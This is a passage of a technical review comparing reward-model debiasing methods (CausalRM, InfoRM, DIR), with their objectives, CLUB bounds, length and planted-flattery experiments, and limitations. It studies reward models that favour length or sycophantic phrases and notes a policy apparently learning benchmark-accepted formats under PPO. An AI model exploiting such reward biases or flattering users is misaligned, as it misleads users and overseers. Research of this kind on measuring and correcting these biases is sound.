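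Removing the adversary lowered CausalRM's score on the phrase test with familiar sources by 3.3 points, and removing both KL penalties lowered it by 24.6. The adversary's benefit is hard to explain from the objective alone, because the adversary acts on a summary that the reward head does not take as input.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the reward models respond to correctness by replacing only the final answer of a correct maths solution with a wrong one. CausalRM gave the altered solution a lower score in 86.1% of cases, the ordinary reward model in 65.0%, and InfoRM in 29.1%. PPO with InfoRM reduced average accuracy on two maths benchmarks from 66.9% to 48.0%, largely because the policy stopped writing its final answer in the required box. PPO with CausalRM raised accuracy to 74.0%.

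InfoRM's compression had apparently removed useful as well as irrelevant information. The comparison may exaggerate the problem, though, because Yang and colleagues used the recommended KL weight of 0.1 for InfoRM but 0.001 for CausalRM.

### The objective behind DIR

Li and colleagues call their method DIR, short for "debiasing via information optimization for reward models". They agree that compression alone cannot guarantee the removal of a given bias, so they name the bias and penalise information about it specifically. For a pair of responses with bias attribute b, the objective is to maximise

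I(preference; prompt and responses) − λ × I(preference; b)

where λ sets the strength of the correction. As in InfoRM, training replaces each term with a bound.

**Useful information.** The first term has a lower bound:

I(preference; prompt and responses) ≥ H(preference) − average Bradley-Terry loss

H is the entropy of the label, or the uncertainty about which response won before anyone reads them. If both are equally likely to win, H is ln 2, or 0.693 nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). A reward model that scores everything the same has a loss of 0.693 and a bound of zero. With a loss of 0.5, the bound is 0.193. Since H does not depend on the reward model, reducing the ordinary loss is the same as raising the bound. A length bonus that lowers the loss therefore raises the bound too, so the objective relies entirely on the second term to remove bias.

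**Bias information.** The second term has an upper bound, which comes in two steps:

I(preference; b) ≤ I(h; b) ≤ CLUB(h; b)

Here h is the reward model's hidden state, its final-layer activations. The reward head computes the preference from h, so the preference cannot contain information about b that h lacks. To get h, Li and colleagues subtract the rejected response's activations from the chosen response's, which worked slightly better than concatenating the two.

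CLUB, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound, uses a small classifier q that predicts b from h. For a batch of B pairs, the quantity to minimise is

L_debias = (1/B) Σᵢ [ log q(bᵢ | hᵢ) − (1/B) Σⱼ log q(bⱼ | hᵢ) ]

The first logarithm measures how well the classifier predicts each pair's own label, and the second measures how well the same predictions fit labels from the whole batch. If h contains no information about b, the two are equal on average and the loss is zero. The paper prints this loss with a minus sign in both its equation and its algorithm, which would train the reward model to increase the information, but the surrounding text makes clear that Li and colleagues intend to reduce it.

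Suppose the chosen response is longer in half of the pairs, and the classifier gives 90% probability to one label for each pair and is right 90% of the time. The average log-probability is −0.325 for the pairs' own labels and −1.204 for labels drawn from the whole batch, so CLUB is 0.879. The true mutual information is 0.368, so CLUB is a valid but loose upper bound.

Training alternates between the classifier and the reward model:

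1. Take a batch of preference pairs, each with a label for b, and compute the hidden states.
2. Update the classifier for one or more steps so that it predicts b better.
3. Compute the Bradley-Terry loss and L_debias with the updated classifier.
4. Update the reward model to reduce the Bradley-Terry loss + λ × L_debias.

Li and colleagues use a two-layer classifier and set λ to 1. Training took 67 minutes, compared with 50 for an ordinary reward model.

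### Results for length

For length, b records only whether the chosen response is longer than the rejected one. Li and colleagues considered an exact token count too hard to predict from the hidden state. DIR lowered the Pearson correlation between score and length on RM-Bench from 0.533 to 0.468, which was the lowest of the methods they compared but still substantial. Some of the remaining correlation may come from differences between prompts, which DIR would not remove because its label only compares responses within a pair.

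They then ran PPO on Llama 3.1 8B with each reward model. The first column of the table is the average score on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following. The other columns are win rates against a GPT-4 model on AlpacaEval.

| Reward used for PPO | Benchmark average | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 62.83 | not reported | not reported |
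| Skywork, uncorrected | 63.31 | 13.2% | 29.4% |
| Fixed length penalty | 61.36 | not reported | not reported |
| Product of experts | 63.14 | 11.4% | 26.6% |
| ALBM | 63.92 | 10.6% | 26.8% |
| InfoRM | 62.80 | 11.0% | 25.2% |
| DIR | 66.20 | 19.7% | 31.3% |

DIR ranks first in every column. On a separate set of difficult prompts, its answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 722 for ALBM and 754 for the starting model.

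About three quarters of DIR's improvement in average benchmark score over the starting model comes from TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. PPO on general instructions is unlikely to teach a model that many facts, so the policy probably learned to answer in a form that the benchmark accepts. Without TriviaQA, DIR's average is still 2.1 points above ALBM's.

Adding L_debias to DPO allowed a comparison with Park and colleagues' linear length penalty. Llama 3.1 won 44.1% of comparisons against the starting model after ordinary DPO, 46.6% with the length penalty and 49.1% with DIR. A second, less heavily trained model won 38.6%, 41.0% and 45.3%. The two corrections produced answers of nearly the same length, so length does not explain DIR's advantage. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of linearity, because DIR also acts on a different part of the model.

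A stronger correction shifted the bias more than it improved judgement. Raising λ from 1 to 10 increased accuracy from 47.9% to 64.4% on RM-Bench Hard, where the wrong answer has the richer style. But accuracy fell from 88.9% to 74.9% on Easy and from 73.6% to 71.3% on Normal, where style cannot help. Accuracy on RewardBench also dropped significantly, which Li and colleagues describe as over-correction.

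### Planted flattery, alone and with length

To test sycophancy, Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to one response in 20%, 40% or 80% of training pairs. In the settings below, they added it to the chosen response 70% of the time. The table shows accuracy on test pairs where the phrase appears in the rejected response.

| Share of training pairs with the phrase | Ordinary | InfoRM | DIR |
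|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83.1% | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| 40% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 88.6% |
| 80% | 79.7% | 84.0% | 86.2% |

They also tried giving the phrase to the chosen response 50% or 30% of the time. DIR was the most accurate method in eight of the nine settings, but on test pairs without the phrase, it beat InfoRM in only five of them. In the three settings shown in the table, InfoRM achieved at least 66% of DIR's improvement without anyone specifying the phrase as a bias. In the other six, the figure ranged from 8% to 81%. Compression can therefore weaken a bias that predicts the label, even though its objective does not require this.

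Like the test by Wang and colleagues, this one uses a fixed phrase. A reward model could give no extra reward for the phrase and still score answers higher when they endorse a user's mistake in different words.

To correct length and flattery together, Li and colleagues gave each bias its own classifier and L_debias term. The flattery column below again shows accuracy when the phrase is in the rejected response.

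| Phrase in training pairs | Correction | RM-Bench accuracy | Correlation with length | Accuracy under flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | None | 67.25% | 0.4807 | 82.6% |
| 40% | Length only | 68.44% | 0.4235 | not reported |
| 40% | Flattery only | not reported | not reported | 88.6% |
| 40% | Both | 69.96% | 0.4446 | 84.4% |
| 80% | None | 65.76% | 0.4666 | 79.7% |
| 80% | Length only | 68.53% | 0.4081 | not reported |
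| 80% | Flattery only | not reported | not reported | 86.2% |
| 80% | Both | 68.85% | 0.4235 | 85.1% |

The joint correction gave the highest overall accuracy and improved on the ordinary reward model for both biases. But each correction removed less of its bias when combined with the other. When the phrase appeared in 40% of pairs, the joint version kept 63% of the reduction in length correlation and only 30% of the gain against flattery. When the phrase appeared in 80% of pairs, it kept 74% and 83%, respectively. Li and colleagues call this a controlled trade-off.

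Two separate terms also have the same weakness as separate Pearson penalties. A hidden state could contain no information about either attribute alone and still reveal their combination, as in the example of bold text and lists. A single classifier that predicts all four combinations would fix this, but the paper does not try one.

### How far DIR handles non-linear bias

Li and colleagues say that DIR can handle "more sophisticated types of biases with non-linear correlations". Mutual information can capture non-linear correlations, but the way they apply it loses some of this ability.

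The preference and the bias label in the objective are both binary, so zero correlation between them already guarantees independence, and mutual information adds nothing there. However, DIR constrains the hidden state as well as the preference and the score. Suppose the chosen response beats the rejected one by exactly 3 points whenever it is shorter, and by either 1 or 5 points, equally often, when it is longer. The average margin is the same, so a linear measure would not detect the difference. A two-layer classifier could learn to tell from the margin whether the chosen response is longer, and DIR would penalise the pattern. DIR can also remove information about the attribute that the score does not yet use.

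A bigger limitation is that the label b has the same value whether the chosen response is 10 tokens longer or 1,000. The earlier reward model, whose score depends only on length and peaks at 300 tokens, prefers a 300-token answer by 4 points to either a 100-token or a 500-token one. The preferred answer is longer in the first pair and shorter in the second. If all combinations of lengths are equally common, every margin occurs equally often with each label, so the mutual information between margin and label is zero. A hidden state that stored only the distance from 300 tokens would pass DIR's test. MMD with length bins would detect this bias.

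DIR can also overcorrect, for the same reason that balancing the preference data can. If the chosen response wins by a wider margin when it is longer, even a perfect quality score contains information about which response was longer. Deducting points for length could even out the margins and remove that information, but it would create a new bias against length. Li and colleagues criticize MMD for flattening real differences, and the same criticism applies to DIR, their own method.

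The guarantee also depends on the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier gave both labels 50% probability every time, CLUB would be zero even where the true mutual information was 0.368, so it would not be an upper bound. The proof in the paper's appendix covers a classifier that matches the true probabilities exactly. For a trained classifier, Li and colleagues rely on earlier work showing that the bound becomes more accurate as the classifier improves, which is why they retrain it on every batch.

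Their evidence on length is also inconclusive. They mainly measure success with the Pearson coefficient, which they criticise, though they also plot average scores by length and report a flatter curve for DIR. Their baselines include ALBM, which builds on *ODIN*'s Pearson penalty, but not *ODIN* itself. The format test does include a pure Pearson penalty, which removed the bias about as well as DIR did. They run no experiment with a deliberately added nonlinear bias that a linear penalty should miss and DIR should catch.
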